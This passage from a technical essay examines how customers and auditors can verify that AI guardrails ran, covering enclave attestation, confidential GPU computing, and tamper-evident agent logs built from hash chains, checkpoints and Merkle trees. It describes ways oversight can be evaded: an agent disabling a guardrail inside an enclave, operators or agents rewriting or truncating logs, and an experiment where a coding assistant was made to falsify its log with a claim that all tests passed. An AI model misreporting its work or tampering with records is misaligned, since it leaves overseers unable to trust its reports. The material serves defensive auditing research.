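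The remedy is a nonce, a new random number that the customer chooses for each request. The program includes it in the commitment, for example as d = Hash(n, x, r). If someone reuses Monday's document on Tuesday, the check fails because the nonce is different. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* lists an optional nonce field in the Nitro document and leaves the two parties to agree on how to use it.

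Jin and colleagues' formula has no nonce. The sample document on their project page has a timestamp, though, so a customer could reject any document more than a minute old. That would stop the Tuesday replay but not a replay made within a minute.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues designed their system for developers who want to prove that they run a guardrail without publishing their agent. The public part of the software is the program f, which contains the guardrail, its configuration and the code that sends everything through the guardrail. The private part is the developer's agent, which f receives as the secret input s after the platform has measured f. The developer can therefore rewrite the agent's instructions without revealing them or changing the measurement m.

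Customers get no assurance about the private part. An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might disable the guardrail after the measurement, and the attestation would still look correct. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only text from the developer, never executable code. A dishonest developer could also study the public guardrail and write instructions that get bad answers past it, so Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the attestation as proof of safety.

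The experiments used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and chat on messaging platforms, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its language model. A Nitro enclave ran an image containing a small Linux system, the guardrail and a script that restricts network access. The script starts a proxy inside the enclave, and OpenClaw can reach a language model only through this proxy. The proxy applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs, which partly meets Anderson's requirement that a check always be invoked.

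They tried two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 is an 8-billion-parameter classifier that predicts whether a request or response is unsafe, and Loki extracts factual claims from an answer and searches the web to check them. Both guardrails make mistakes, which an attestation does not correct.

### What the tamper tests covered

Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering:

| Change | How verification exposed it | Detected |
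|---|---|---|
| One line of the guardrail's code | Measurement did not match | 10 of 10 |
| One random byte of the attestation | Signature was invalid | 100 of 100 |
| The response shown to the user | Hash did not match | 100 of 100 |

Hashes and signatures should produce perfect scores, so the tests mainly confirm that the researchers connected the parts correctly. The tests did not simulate a replayed answer, a dishonest outside service, or an agent that attacks the guardrail from inside the enclave.

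Neither language model ran in the enclave. The program called GPT-5.1 over the internet and Llama Guard through OpenRouter, a commercial router of the kind that can alter traffic. The attestation therefore covers the code that sent a text to be classified and acted on the answer, but not the weights that produced the answer. If the service had substituted a cheaper classifier, or returned "safe" every time, m would have been the same.

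The enclave can check a service's certificate to confirm that it has reached the real service, and anyone can read the public code to see which services the enclave calls. Jin and colleagues let the customer decide whether to trust those services. This leaves a large gap for a customer who wants proof that Llama Guard itself ran.

### What the proof costs

Work inside the enclave took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server because data had to pass through extra encryption and network proxies. In one test, a Llama Guard check took 547 milliseconds instead of 421, and generating a response took 2,828 milliseconds instead of 2,050. These percentages are rough because response times varied widely.

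Creating the attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and verifying it took the customer about 5. Adding the averages for one classifier check, one response and one attestation gives about 3.5 seconds, compared with 2.5 without the enclave. Only a tenth of the extra second comes from the attestation. A chat user might accept the delay, but an agent that makes dozens of model calls in a row would slow down noticeably.

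The enclave server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that can run OpenClaw. Most of the difference arises because a Nitro enclave has to hold its whole system in memory, which requires a larger machine. A month of continuous use would cost about $140 on the enclave server and $8 on the ordinary one. The ratio would probably be smaller for an operator that already uses large servers, but Jin and colleagues did not test that case.

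### The Telegram demonstration

Jin and colleagues also put an agent on Telegram, where users can ask it to attest an answer. This version leaves the request out of the commitment, so d = Hash(r). A proof for the reply "Yes, that is safe" shows that the reply went through the guardrail, but not which question it answered.

The printed example also shows the user a different reply from the one in the attestation. A user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new cryptocurrency token. The visible reply warns against putting in "the entire $20,000", while the text in the attestation begins "No. Do not put the whole". If the example is an accurate transcript, the hash of the visible reply would not match d. The agent probably writes its answer twice, once for the attestation tool and once for the user. Ordinary code that hashed the outgoing message would avoid the mismatch.

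Attesting only on request is also a weakness, because the developer handles the messages and could send those that ask for proof to the enclave and the rest to an unguarded agent.

### Bringing the model inside

For attestation to cover a classifier's weights as well as the code that calls it, an operator has to run the classifier in a TEE. Any developer could do this with Llama Guard, whose weights are public, but only OpenAI or a partner with the weights could do it with GPT-5.1. Because weights usually load after launch, the measured code would also need to check their hash.

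Large models run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. NVIDIA has offered a protected mode on its GPUs since the H100 generation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that this mode works only with a TEE on the main processor, and that data passing between the two is encrypted. The GPU signs its own attestation, so a customer has two attestations to verify. Gu and colleagues also found the system hard to inspect because NVIDIA keeps most of it closed.

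Confidential computing can now run with little loss of performance. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel's TDX in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran the same models from the same disks with confidential computing on and off. With it on, a model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. At a 3% loss, an operator that needs 100 GPUs without confidential computing would need about 103 with it.

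Poorly configured software reduces performance far more. On a single GPU, an 8-billion-parameter model lost 34% to 39% of its performance with an unmodified release of SGLang, a program for serving language models. Normally the GPU works on the next token while the previous one is being copied to the main processor, but in protected mode it had to wait for each copy. Moving the copying to a separate worker, along with other changes, reduced the loss to under 1% in a test with a larger model.

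Commands from the main processor to the GPU are another source of delay. Each took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 with protection, an increase of about 12. One serving program issued about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which comes to

185 × 12.25 ≈ 2,270 microseconds, or about 2.3 milliseconds.

That raised the time per step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this slowdown by recording many commands in advance and sending them as one. In an artificial test, this cut the protected version's running time from 2.41 times that of the unprotected version to 1.04 times.

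When a model is spread over several GPUs, the loss also depends on the length of the output. With eight GPUs, it was 14.4% for replies of 256 tokens and 1.1% for replies of 2,048. Most of the loss comes from encrypted traffic between GPUs while they process the prompt, and a longer reply spreads that overhead over more tokens. Guardrail classifiers large enough to need several GPUs could therefore have a larger loss, because they process a long text and return a short verdict. A classifier the size of Llama Guard fits on one GPU and has no such traffic. Asad and Grunseid did not test either kind of classifier.

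The researchers work for Confidential.ai, a company that sells confidential computing, and they did not measure attestation or start-up time. Their results come from a single server, where one-off runs varied by about two percentage points. The best figures require software changes that standard releases did not yet include. An operator that installs ordinary software today should probably expect more than 3%.

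### Why a measurement needs source code behind it

Jin and colleagues' project page gives an expected measurement of 96 characters, beginning 998908. Nobody can recover the program from this value. The platform will also sign the measurement of a guardrail with a back door.

The page gives customers two ways to get the expected value. They can compute it from an image the developer has released, but a match then shows only that the developer runs that image. If they instead rebuild the image from the published source code, a match shows that the enclave runs that source, which they or someone they trust can read.

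Rebuilding works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces exactly the same image. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible. Asad and colleagues mention compilers whose output varies between runs, packages without fixed versions, and timestamps inside the finished files. Any of these changes the measurement, and a customer could not tell whether the change came from a harmless timestamp or a back door. Developers therefore have to pin every version and remove every other source of variation.

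Customers also have to compare the right value. AWS splits the measurement into several registers, including PCR0 for the whole image, PCR1 for the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and boot data, and PCR2 for the applications. Customers who follow the project page's instructions compare PCR2. By AWS's definitions, a developer could then alter the kernel under an unchanged guardrail without changing that value. Comparing PCR0 as well would reveal the change.

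AEGIS, the attested router by Xie and colleagues, makes the link to source code part of its protocol. For each release, the operator publishes the source, the build instructions and the resulting measurement, signs them together and enters them in a public log. The customer then does the following:

1. Verify the operator's signature.
2. Review the source, or have a coding agent review it.
3. Confirm that the release is in the public log, and that the log has not dropped or rewritten anything since the last visit.
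4. Rebuild the image and compare its measurement with the published one.
5. Save that measurement as the only acceptable one.

The log makes it harder for an operator to prepare a special build for one customer, because everyone can see the entry. The code review is the weakest step. When two coding agents audited a version with planted faults, Claude Code found them all and Codex missed two. One of the faults Codex missed was a mismatch in a request's destination, which is serious in a program meant to stop data from going to the wrong place. Neither agent raised a false alarm on the clean version.

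AEGIS has 851 lines of trusted code, not counting the Linux base, the compiler and the toolkit that runs the enclave. Xie and colleagues expect the wider community to review these components once for everyone. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the most similar open-source gateway.

Every update to the measured code requires a new review, which could be a burden for guardrails that change whenever someone finds a new jailbreak. Customers can instead accept any measurement signed with a key they already trust. This speeds up updates, but whoever holds the key can approve a bad build. Giving the key to an outside reviewer would be safer than leaving it with the operator.

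### Checking before sending anything

Proof-of-Guardrail gives the customer evidence after the response arrives. By then a dishonest operator has seen the request, and an agent may have acted on the response. AEGIS has the customer check before sending the request, using a sidecar, a small program on the customer's computer.

The sidecar opens a connection to the router and sends a nonce. The enclave returns an attestation containing the measurement, the nonce and a hash of the certificate that secures this connection. The sidecar verifies the signature and confirms that debug mode is off. It then checks that the measurement matches the saved one, the nonce matches the one it sent and the hash matches the certificate on the live connection. If any check fails, it sends nothing more.

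The certificate check stops the operator from passing the test with a genuine enclave and then receiving the request on another machine. Only the attested enclave has the private key for that certificate, so the operator's ordinary software relays only encrypted data. When Xie and colleagues changed the certificate after a successful check, the connection failed before the new endpoint could handle a request.

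This arrangement suits streamed responses because the secure connection in AEGIS protects each piece as it arrives. A hash of the whole response is available only at the end, by which time a coding agent may already have started executing a tool call. Jin and colleagues turned streaming off in their system for simplicity, although they say their approach could support it.

The relay adds roughly 6 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay without an enclave added 3.7, so the enclave and sidecar account for only about 2. Large requests take longer, with a total of 52 milliseconds for one megabyte and 183 for four. Setting up an attested session takes another 12 milliseconds.

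AEGIS passes text along without evaluating it, so it does not show that a guardrail ran. An operator could put a guardrail in the same position, but reviewers would have more code to read.

### Attesting each response or only at start-up

Attesting only at start-up saves time when an agent makes many calls. If a coding agent called a model 200 times in one session, attesting each call at 98 milliseconds would add almost 20 seconds. Attestation in AEGIS would take 12 milliseconds for the whole session.

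A start-up attestation doesn't prove which program is answering a customer unless it is tied to the customer's connection. The operator could start the approved program on one machine, show customers its attestation, and answer them from another machine running a different program. When the attestation is tied to the connection, as in AEGIS, the customer knows that every response over that connection came from the measured program. If that program contains a guardrail that responses cannot bypass, every response also went through the guardrail.

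The customer cannot easily pass that assurance on. A saved transcript does not prove to a court or an insurer what came over the connection, because the customer could have edited it. An attestation for each response is a signed document that anyone can check. It also works where the customer has no direct connection to the enclave, as on Telegram.

As a compromise between the two, the enclave can create its own signing key at start-up. The platform attests the key once, and the enclave then uses it to sign a hash of each response. The open-source gateway that Xie and colleagues compare with AEGIS attests its image and signs responses in roughly this way. Xie and colleagues object that customers can check the signature only after handing over their data. An operator can combine a check before customers send data with a signed receipt afterwards, and they suggest adding such receipts to AEGIS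 for customers who want to check offline.

The platform measures the program only at load time, so each later attestation repeats the same m with a new d. If an attacker exploits a bug and takes over the running guardrail, the attestations will still contain the approved measurement. Restarting the enclave regularly would limit how long the attacker stays in control, unless the attacker could get back in through the same bug.

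Attestations also become harder to check as they age. AWS's validation instructions require every certificate in the chain to be valid on the current date, but AWS says a Nitro enclave's certificate expires three hours after it is issued. A customer who followed the instructions literally would reject a genuine attestation the next day. Someone checking it a year later would have to check whether the certificate was valid at the time given in the document, and would ideally have separate evidence that the document existed at that time.

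An attestation covers only the response it belongs to. A customer who requires one for every response will notice if any are missing. But an auditor who arrives later sees only the attestations that somebody kept, and cannot tell how many other responses the operator sent without one.

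## Logs that reveal later changes

Most logs are text files or database tables, and whoever administers them can change a line without leaving a trace. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) read the documentation of eleven tools that record AI agents' actions and found none that made its stored records tamper-evident. An operator that discovers a guardrail failure could therefore rewrite the record before an auditor arrives, and so could an intruder or an agent. Brömme (2026) reports in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in documented attempts to edit or delete evidence in the agents' transcripts.

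### A chain of hashes

The simplest remedy is a hash chain, which calculates each entry's hash from its content and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

The first entry has no predecessor, so the designer picks a fixed starting value for h₀. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the word "GENESIS" in its open-source logging library, with SHA-256 as the hash.

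Suppose a log records only the output classifier's score for each response, and the service should block anything above 0.50. The second response scored 0.93, but a fault let it reach the customer. An engineer hides the fault by changing 0.93 to 0.03 in the log. The table uses the toy hash from earlier, except that each entry's hash starts from the previous entry's hash instead of zero.

| Entry | Score | Hash in the log | Hash recomputed after the edit |
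|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 6363 | 6363 |
| 2 | 0.93, edited to 0.03 | 5880 | 2665 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 4599 | 2802 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 2960 | 3666 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain finds a mismatch at entry 2. If the engineer replaces 5880 with 2665, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because 4599 depends on 5880. The verifier in Ojewale's library recomputes the chain in this way and reports the position of the first mismatch.

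The auditor also has to hash exactly the same bytes as the logger. If one program writes a score as 0.5 and another as 0.50, the hashes differ and an unaltered log looks altered. Brömme therefore treats fixed field formats, field order and character encoding as part of the security design.

### Why someone else has to hold a checkpoint

The engineer can also replace all three later hashes with 2665, 2802 and 3666, and the chain then passes verification. An ordinary computer could rewrite a chain with a million entries in seconds.

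The rewritten log does end in a different hash, 3666 instead of 2960, so anyone who wrote down 2960 beforehand can tell that something changed. A checkpoint is a systematic way to keep such a record. It is a signed note of the number of entries, the latest hash and the time, and someone other than the log's keeper holds a copy. Kodathala acknowledges that only an outside copy of the latest hash would reveal a complete rewrite of aiAuthZ's log, so his gateway lets operators export that hash.

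Checkpoints also reveal whether someone has deleted entries from the end of the log. If the engineer deletes entries 3 and 4, the remaining two still form a valid chain that ends in 5880. A bare chain therefore can't rule out truncation, although Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log. The auditor needs to know from another source that there should be four entries.

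A checkpoint protects only the entries before it. With hourly checkpoints, an operator that notices a failure before the next checkpoint can rewrite the entries made since the last one, and outsiders will have nothing to compare them with.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested how much each layer of protection adds. They altered a log of 10,000 agent actions at ten positions, including the last two. A hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of the ten. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained that entry's hash. It exposed every change of order but no forks, in which the log's keeper shows two versions of the history to different readers. Each version is a valid chain, so a reader who sees only one can't detect the fork. Comparing the log with checkpoints stored externally exposed all ten forks.

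Adding a tree of hashes, without outside checkpoints, also exposed changes to the last entry, but only because the simulated attacker left the stored tree alone. A log keeper who rebuilt the tree along with the log would escape detection until someone compared the tree with an outside checkpoint.

### Keys that change after every entry

A method from 1998 protects older entries even when an intruder takes over the machine that keeps the log. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, had in mind devices such as electronic wallets, which are only occasionally in contact with a trusted computer at the bank. In outline, the method works like this:

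1. Before the log starts, the device and the trusted computer share a secret key, A₀.
2. For entry j, the device extends a hash chain to get Yⱼ. It then computes a tag Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ), where MAC is a keyed hash such as the HMAC that aiAuthZ uses.
3. The device computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and permanently erases Aⱼ.

The trusted computer still has A₀, so it can compute every later key and check every tag. An intruder cannot compute earlier keys from a later one, because nobody knows a practical way to reverse a good hash function.

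Suppose an intruder takes over after entry 500. The device now holds only A₅₀₁, so the intruder can write anything from entry 501 onwards. To rewrite entry 480, the intruder would need A₄₈₀ for its tag, and the device no longer has that key. The intruder can delete entries 480 to 500 but cannot replace them with plausible ones. Closing the log early at entry 479 doesn't work either, because a proper closing entry needs a tag made with A₄₈₀. The trusted computer will detect the damage the next time it checks the log.

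The protection depends on the device erasing its old keys. An operator that wants to rewrite its own log can keep A₀, so the method protects an honest operator's records against an intruder or a misbehaving agent but does not protect customers from the operator. Customers also cannot check the tags without the secret key, and anyone who has that key can forge tags. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter criticize this whole family of schemes for lacking public verification, and add that the public-key alternatives required heavy computation.

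Schneier and Kelsey say their method is unnecessary if the machine can immediately send each log entry to a trusted computer over a fast, reliable connection. Most hosted AI services have such a connection, so evolving keys are probably more useful for agents that run on laptops and other devices that are often offline.

### Short proofs from a tree of hashes

To check a single entry in a chain, a customer has to process every later entry up to the latest checkpoint. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, shortened such checks by replacing the chain with a Merkle tree. For a log of 80 million events, they estimated that a check would need about 800 megabytes of data with a chain and 3 kilobytes with their tree.

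For a log with eight entries, the keeper builds the tree from the bottom:

- Hash each entry to get h₁ to h₈.
- Hash neighbouring pairs, so that h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), and likewise h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈.
- Hash those in pairs to get h₁₋₄ and h₅₋₈.
- Hash these two to get the root, h₁₋₈, which goes into the checkpoint.

To give the customer an inclusion proof that entry 3 is in the log, the keeper sends her the hashes h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₋₈. The customer hashes entry 3 herself and combines the result with h₄ to get h₃₄. She then combines h₁₂ with h₃₄ to get h₁₋₄, and combines that with h₅₋₈ to get the root. If her root matches the one in the checkpoint, the log contains that exact entry. She learns nothing about the other entries except hashes.

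Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of eight entries needs 3 hashes, and one for a log of about a million (2²⁰) needs 20, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, for an agent log with 10,000 entries.

The keeper can also use a consistency proof to show that a newer log extends an older one without changing it. Suppose an auditor holds Monday's checkpoint for six entries and Tuesday's for eight. The keeper sends h₁₋₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈. The auditor combines h₁₋₄ with h₅₆ to recompute Monday's root. She then combines h₅₆ with h₇₈, and h₁₋₄ with the result, to recompute Tuesday's. If both roots match her checkpoints, the first six entries are the same in both logs. A keeper who altered entry 2 on Monday night could not find three hashes that produce both roots. Once the proof succeeds, the auditor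 can discard Monday's checkpoint.

Both proofs are widely used on the web. Laurie (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, specified them for public logs of website certificates. Browsers rely on these certificates to confirm that they have reached the real site, and anyone can search the logs for wrongly issued ones. The IETF, which publishes internet standards, has since replaced the specification with a second version and expects browsers to eventually refuse certificates missing from the logs. Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Merkle Tree Certificates*, propose building the logging into the certificate itself.

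A customer's harness could similarly refuse any response that arrives without an inclusion proof. It would then have to wait for the next checkpoint before acting, unless the log's keeper issued a checkpoint for every response.

These proofs deter a keeper only if somebody asks for them, because, as Crosby and Wallach point out, a keeper who knows that nobody will check an entry can alter it freely. In their design, customers immediately pass every checkpoint they receive to auditors, who demand consistency proofs between the checkpoints. The auditors also expose forks by comparing checkpoints from many customers. The design needs at least one auditor whom the keeper can't corrupt.

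### What an entry should contain

A verifiable log is of little use if its entries leave out what an investigator needs, so an operator should record at least six things for each guardrail decision. The examples are from the invoice assistant.

| Field | Example | What a later reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper version | Hash of the gate's program image | Find the code that ran and compare it with an attested measurement |
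| Policy version | Hash of the file with rules and thresholds | Find out whether the threshold was 0.50 or 0.90 |
| Hash of the input | Hash of the customer's message and the proposed call | Confirm that a disputed message is the one the gate checked |
| Verdict | Allow, deny or refer to a person | Separate a guardrail's mistake from a failure to run it |
| Action taken | Email sent, with the address | Check that the harness followed the verdict |
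| Time | Time and sequence number | Place the decision before or after a change of settings |

The verdict and the action need separate fields because they may not match. In the four-entry example, the score of 0.93 looks harmless if the reader assumes the service blocked the response. Bindschaedler and colleagues go further and record the call the model proposed, the policy's verdict, any human approval, the call that actually ran, and its effects. If something rewrote the accountant's address between approval and execution, the proposed and executed calls would differ.

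The log entries also list the documents and tool outputs that the agent consulted, the versions of its code, and any other agent that delegated the task. They leave out the model's reasoning because it varies between providers and raises privacy problems, and because some providers' contracts may forbid logging it.

Named fields also speed up searches. In a simulated attack, the researchers looked for the guardrail check on a destructive command. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of which was correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. The comparison overstates the new format's advantage, since the researchers planted the failures themselves and a mature log-search product would probably beat a simple text search.

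The time in an entry comes from the operator's clock, which the operator can set. An outside checkpoint limits how far the operator can exploit this. As Brömme notes, a checkpoint shows that the record existed by the checkpoint's date, but not when the event happened.

Besides decisions about single requests, Ojewale and colleagues log changes to the live configuration, approvals, and waivers of normal rules, each with the person responsible and a reason. They imagine a bank whose chatbot recommended an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators would need to know which instructions and guardrail settings were live that day and who had approved them. In many companies, this information is scattered across several systems and email threads. Such entries, with outside checkpoints, could have supplied the dated record missing in the Grok case.

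### Where to keep the checkpoints

Operators have four main places to put checkpoints, apart from simply sending them to customers.

| Place | What a reader has to rely on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | The storage provider and whoever controls the account | The operator usually controls the account |
| Public transparency log | The log's operator and any witnesses | The log itself may show different histories to different readers |
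| Timestamping service | The service's clock and signing key | The service may sign two conflicting checkpoints |
| Blockchain | The network's continued operation | Fees, and readers must know which account is genuine |

**Write-once storage** can hold the whole log as well as its checkpoints. It prevents deletions, which cryptography can only reveal. Schneier and Kelsey recommended writable CDs or a paper printout, and noted that the astronomer Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Amazon, Microsoft and Google now sell cloud storage that blocks deletion of a file before a set date. An intruder who takes over the logging machine can't remove entries already stored this way. Write-once storage protects customers less, since the operator decides what to write and who may read it. Brömme makes the same point about any log in the operator's own domain.

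**A timestamping service** receives a hash of the log, adds the time and signs both. The operator doesn't have to reveal the log itself, and the cost is low. However, the signature confirms only the date. A dishonest operator could have both branches of a fork timestamped and show different branches to different customers.

**A public transparency log** deals with that problem better because everyone can see what the operator submitted. The company that runs the log might still show different versions to different readers. Seyedkazemi Ardebili adds independent witnesses who also sign each checkpoint, so a reader can reject any checkpoint without their signatures. NovaFabric combines these witnesses with a timestamping service and write-once storage, but no independent verifier has yet tried its full procedure.

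**A blockchain** is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. In Agent Flight Recorder, the recorder groups events into batches, builds a Merkle tree for each batch and publishes

Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁),

where Mₜ is the root of batch t. Each published value depends on the previous one, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. If the operator publishes two values for the same batch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

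More frequent checkpoints leave less time for undetected rewriting but cost more. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated the fees for 100,000 events that arrive once a second. They compared Ethereum, a large blockchain, with a "layer 2" network, which bundles transactions before settling them on Ethereum:

| Events per checkpoint | Time between checkpoints | Ethereum | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
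| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |

The researchers measured the computation on a test network and assumed the prices, so actual fees may be quite different.

They recommend a blockchain for organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party, and say that a timestamping service or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for those that have. I expect most AI customers to be in the second group, because they already have a contract with the operator that could name a timestamping service or an auditor. A blockchain also still requires some agreement. The customer has to learn from another source which account belongs to the operator, and someone has to preserve the log, because without it the checkpoint proves only that a log existed.

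Operators could also put the latest checkpoint in every response. Any customer who kept one could then expose a later rewrite of the entries it covers. Schneier and Kelsey suggest a related arrangement, in which separate machines regularly record each other's latest hash in their own logs.

### What tamper evidence adds to the cost of logging

Agent Flight Recorder takes a median of 47.6 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20.3 for an ordinary log. Tamper evidence and the richer format therefore add about 27 microseconds. The paper's summary overstates this by counting all 48 microseconds as added time. Both figures are tiny compared with the time Jin and colleagues measured for a single Llama Guard check.

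About one event in a hundred takes much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because that is when the recorder builds the tree and signs the checkpoint. A production system could sign in the background. Storage grows from 272 to 512 bytes per event. At a million events a day, that means 512 megabytes daily instead of 272.

These figures come from one Apple computer and artificial workloads. In a replay of 38 events from real coding-agent sessions, the full system added about 14 microseconds per event. The researchers did not compare the system with a timestamping service or another tamper-evident log.

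Bindschaedler and colleagues state explicitly that they do not aim for completeness. The recorder protects the events that reach it, but an action that bypasses it leaves no entry.

### Deleting personal data without breaking the chain

An AI service's logs contain customers' messages, and privacy law may require the operator to delete some of them. In a simple hash chain, deleting a message would look the same as tampering.

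Kodathala's aiAuthZ leaves the message itself out of the log's hash chain, so the message can be deleted later without breaking the chain. One part of each row contains the encrypted message, tool arguments and results. The other contains the decision and a hash of the content, and only this part goes into the row's hash, together with the sequence number and the previous row's hash. When the retention period ends, the gateway empties the encrypted fields, marks the row as redacted and adds a new entry that records the redaction. The hashes still match, so an auditor can confirm that the gateway refused a particular call on a particular day, but can no longer read the call.

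Some personal information may survive deletion. A hash hides a long message well, but someone can recover a short one by hashing guesses until one matches. A ten-digit phone number has only ten billion possibilities, and a modern graphics card can hash them all within a minute. The operator can prevent this by hashing the content together with a random number and later deleting both. The reasons for refusals also remain in the chain. One of Kodathala's examples contains the path of a forbidden file, and a similar reason for a blocked email might contain the recipient's address.

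Another approach is to keep the encrypted data and destroy the key. Agent Flight Recorder derives a key for each batch from one master secret, and then a key for each event from the batch key. This lets an operator show an auditor three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest. Deleting only an event's key doesn't work, because anyone with the batch key can derive it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the operator must destroy or re-encrypt the batch key. But under their formula, the master secret can also regenerate the batch key, so the data would stay recoverable for as long as the master secret exists. Giving each customer an independent random key would make deletion cleaner, but the operator would have to store and protect many more keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying a key counts as deletion under European privacy law depends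 on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and how easily someone could link the remaining data to a person.

Neither design shortens the log, since the row for each event stays. Crosby and Wallach describe a way to remove old events. Each node of their tree also carries a summary of certain attributes of the events below it. The keeper can use these summaries to prove that every event it removed met an agreed rule, such as being more than a year old and never flagged.

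Passwords and access keys should never get into the log. NovaFabric scans each record for them before sealing it, and attaches a signed note of what it removed and where. In a test, its rules found all 14 types of planted credentials and left nine harmless decoys alone. A credential in a format the rules don't cover would stay in the sealed record, and the note's signature would still be valid.

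## Why an intact log can still be false or incomplete

Hash chains and outside checkpoints protect an entry only once it is in the log. In the four-entry log above, an engineer changed a score from 0.93 to 0.03, and the checkpoint of 2960 exposed the change. If the faulty harness had written 0.03 originally, the log would have ended in 3666, the outside party would have received 3666 as the checkpoint, and every later check would have succeeded. If the harness had written no entry for that response, the other three entries would have formed a valid chain ending in 699.

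A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries, and it is complete if every event has an entry. ISA 315, an international standard for financial auditors, similarly separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event was recorded), and a hash chain doesn't test for either.

Designers of tamper-evident logs tend to acknowledge that an intact log can still be false or incomplete. Bindschaedler and colleagues write that their recorder cannot guarantee that new entries are true once an attacker controls the machine. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots controlled by language models, assumes that its gate writes records correctly and does not guarantee that it logs every event. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades the protection of an agent's records from 0 (none) to 3 (signed), though even a log graded 3 can lack an event. The paper found that only two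 of the approaches it surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

### When the harness is the only writer

Most agents' logs come only from the harness. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether someone who was absent during a run can check such a log. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct does not prove what happened.

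None of the sixteen open-source agent frameworks the researchers examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, but each framework wrote its own log, and the one that added a checksum also computed it itself. The other thirteen had no such log.

A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from a second company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no such record. Human reviewers checked a sample of the audit's other findings but not this one. The audit also left out products whose source code is private, such as Claude Code. An operator can add outside logging to any of these frameworks, so the result describes what they provide by default.

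The team then added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding assistant, and made aider falsify the log while it worked. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a statement the model had never made, saying that every test had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. This follows from how hash chains work, but it is a useful demonstration for anyone who has accepted "our logs are hash-chained" as assurance that the logs are accurate and complete.

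Logs also lose content when nobody interferes. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends three at once, SWE-agent refuses the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor its refusal. Dai and colleagues ran the released version 28 times with GPT-5.5 as the model. On 19 of the runs, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made. In total, 37 of 412 calls were missing:

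- 21 were part of a reply with several calls.
- 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent rejects.
- The researchers could not explain the other two.

Each record looked complete and orderly. An investigator checking whether the model had ever proposed a forbidden command could have searched the whole file and missed it.

SWE-agent seems unusually prone to producing misleading records. Across 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent. The misleading records look like the others, so an investigator would have difficulty picking them out.

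A crash can also cause log entries to be lost. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, points out that if a service sends its answer before saving the log entry, a power failure in between erases the only evidence of an answer the customer has already received. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) observes that research on audit logs has mostly focused on making them immutable, and instead examines whether they stay complete under real load.

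### What a careful reader noticed

Dai and colleagues tested whether a false record can be spotted by reading it closely. They had five harnesses carry out fourteen coding tasks, repeated the runs with models from three companies, and gave the records to three models and a panel of people to read.

Given the record, Claude Sonnet 5 identified what had gone wrong in the code in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. None of these readers identified it in more than 17% of runs when they had only the finished code.

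They were much worse at judging whether to believe the record. The researchers made a single change to a copy of each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had altered what they were reading:

| Reader | Called an altered record altered | Called a clean record altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Three people, by majority | 37% | 10% |

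Gemini caught the most alterations but wrongly flagged two in five clean records. Sonnet was the most useful overall but missed half of the alterations. These alterations were made with some care, and cruder ones would probably be easier to notice.

Even Sonnet's 5% false-positive rate would be a problem in an ordinary audit. If 100 of an operator's 10,000 records were false, Sonnet would flag 49 of them and 495 of the true ones, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct.

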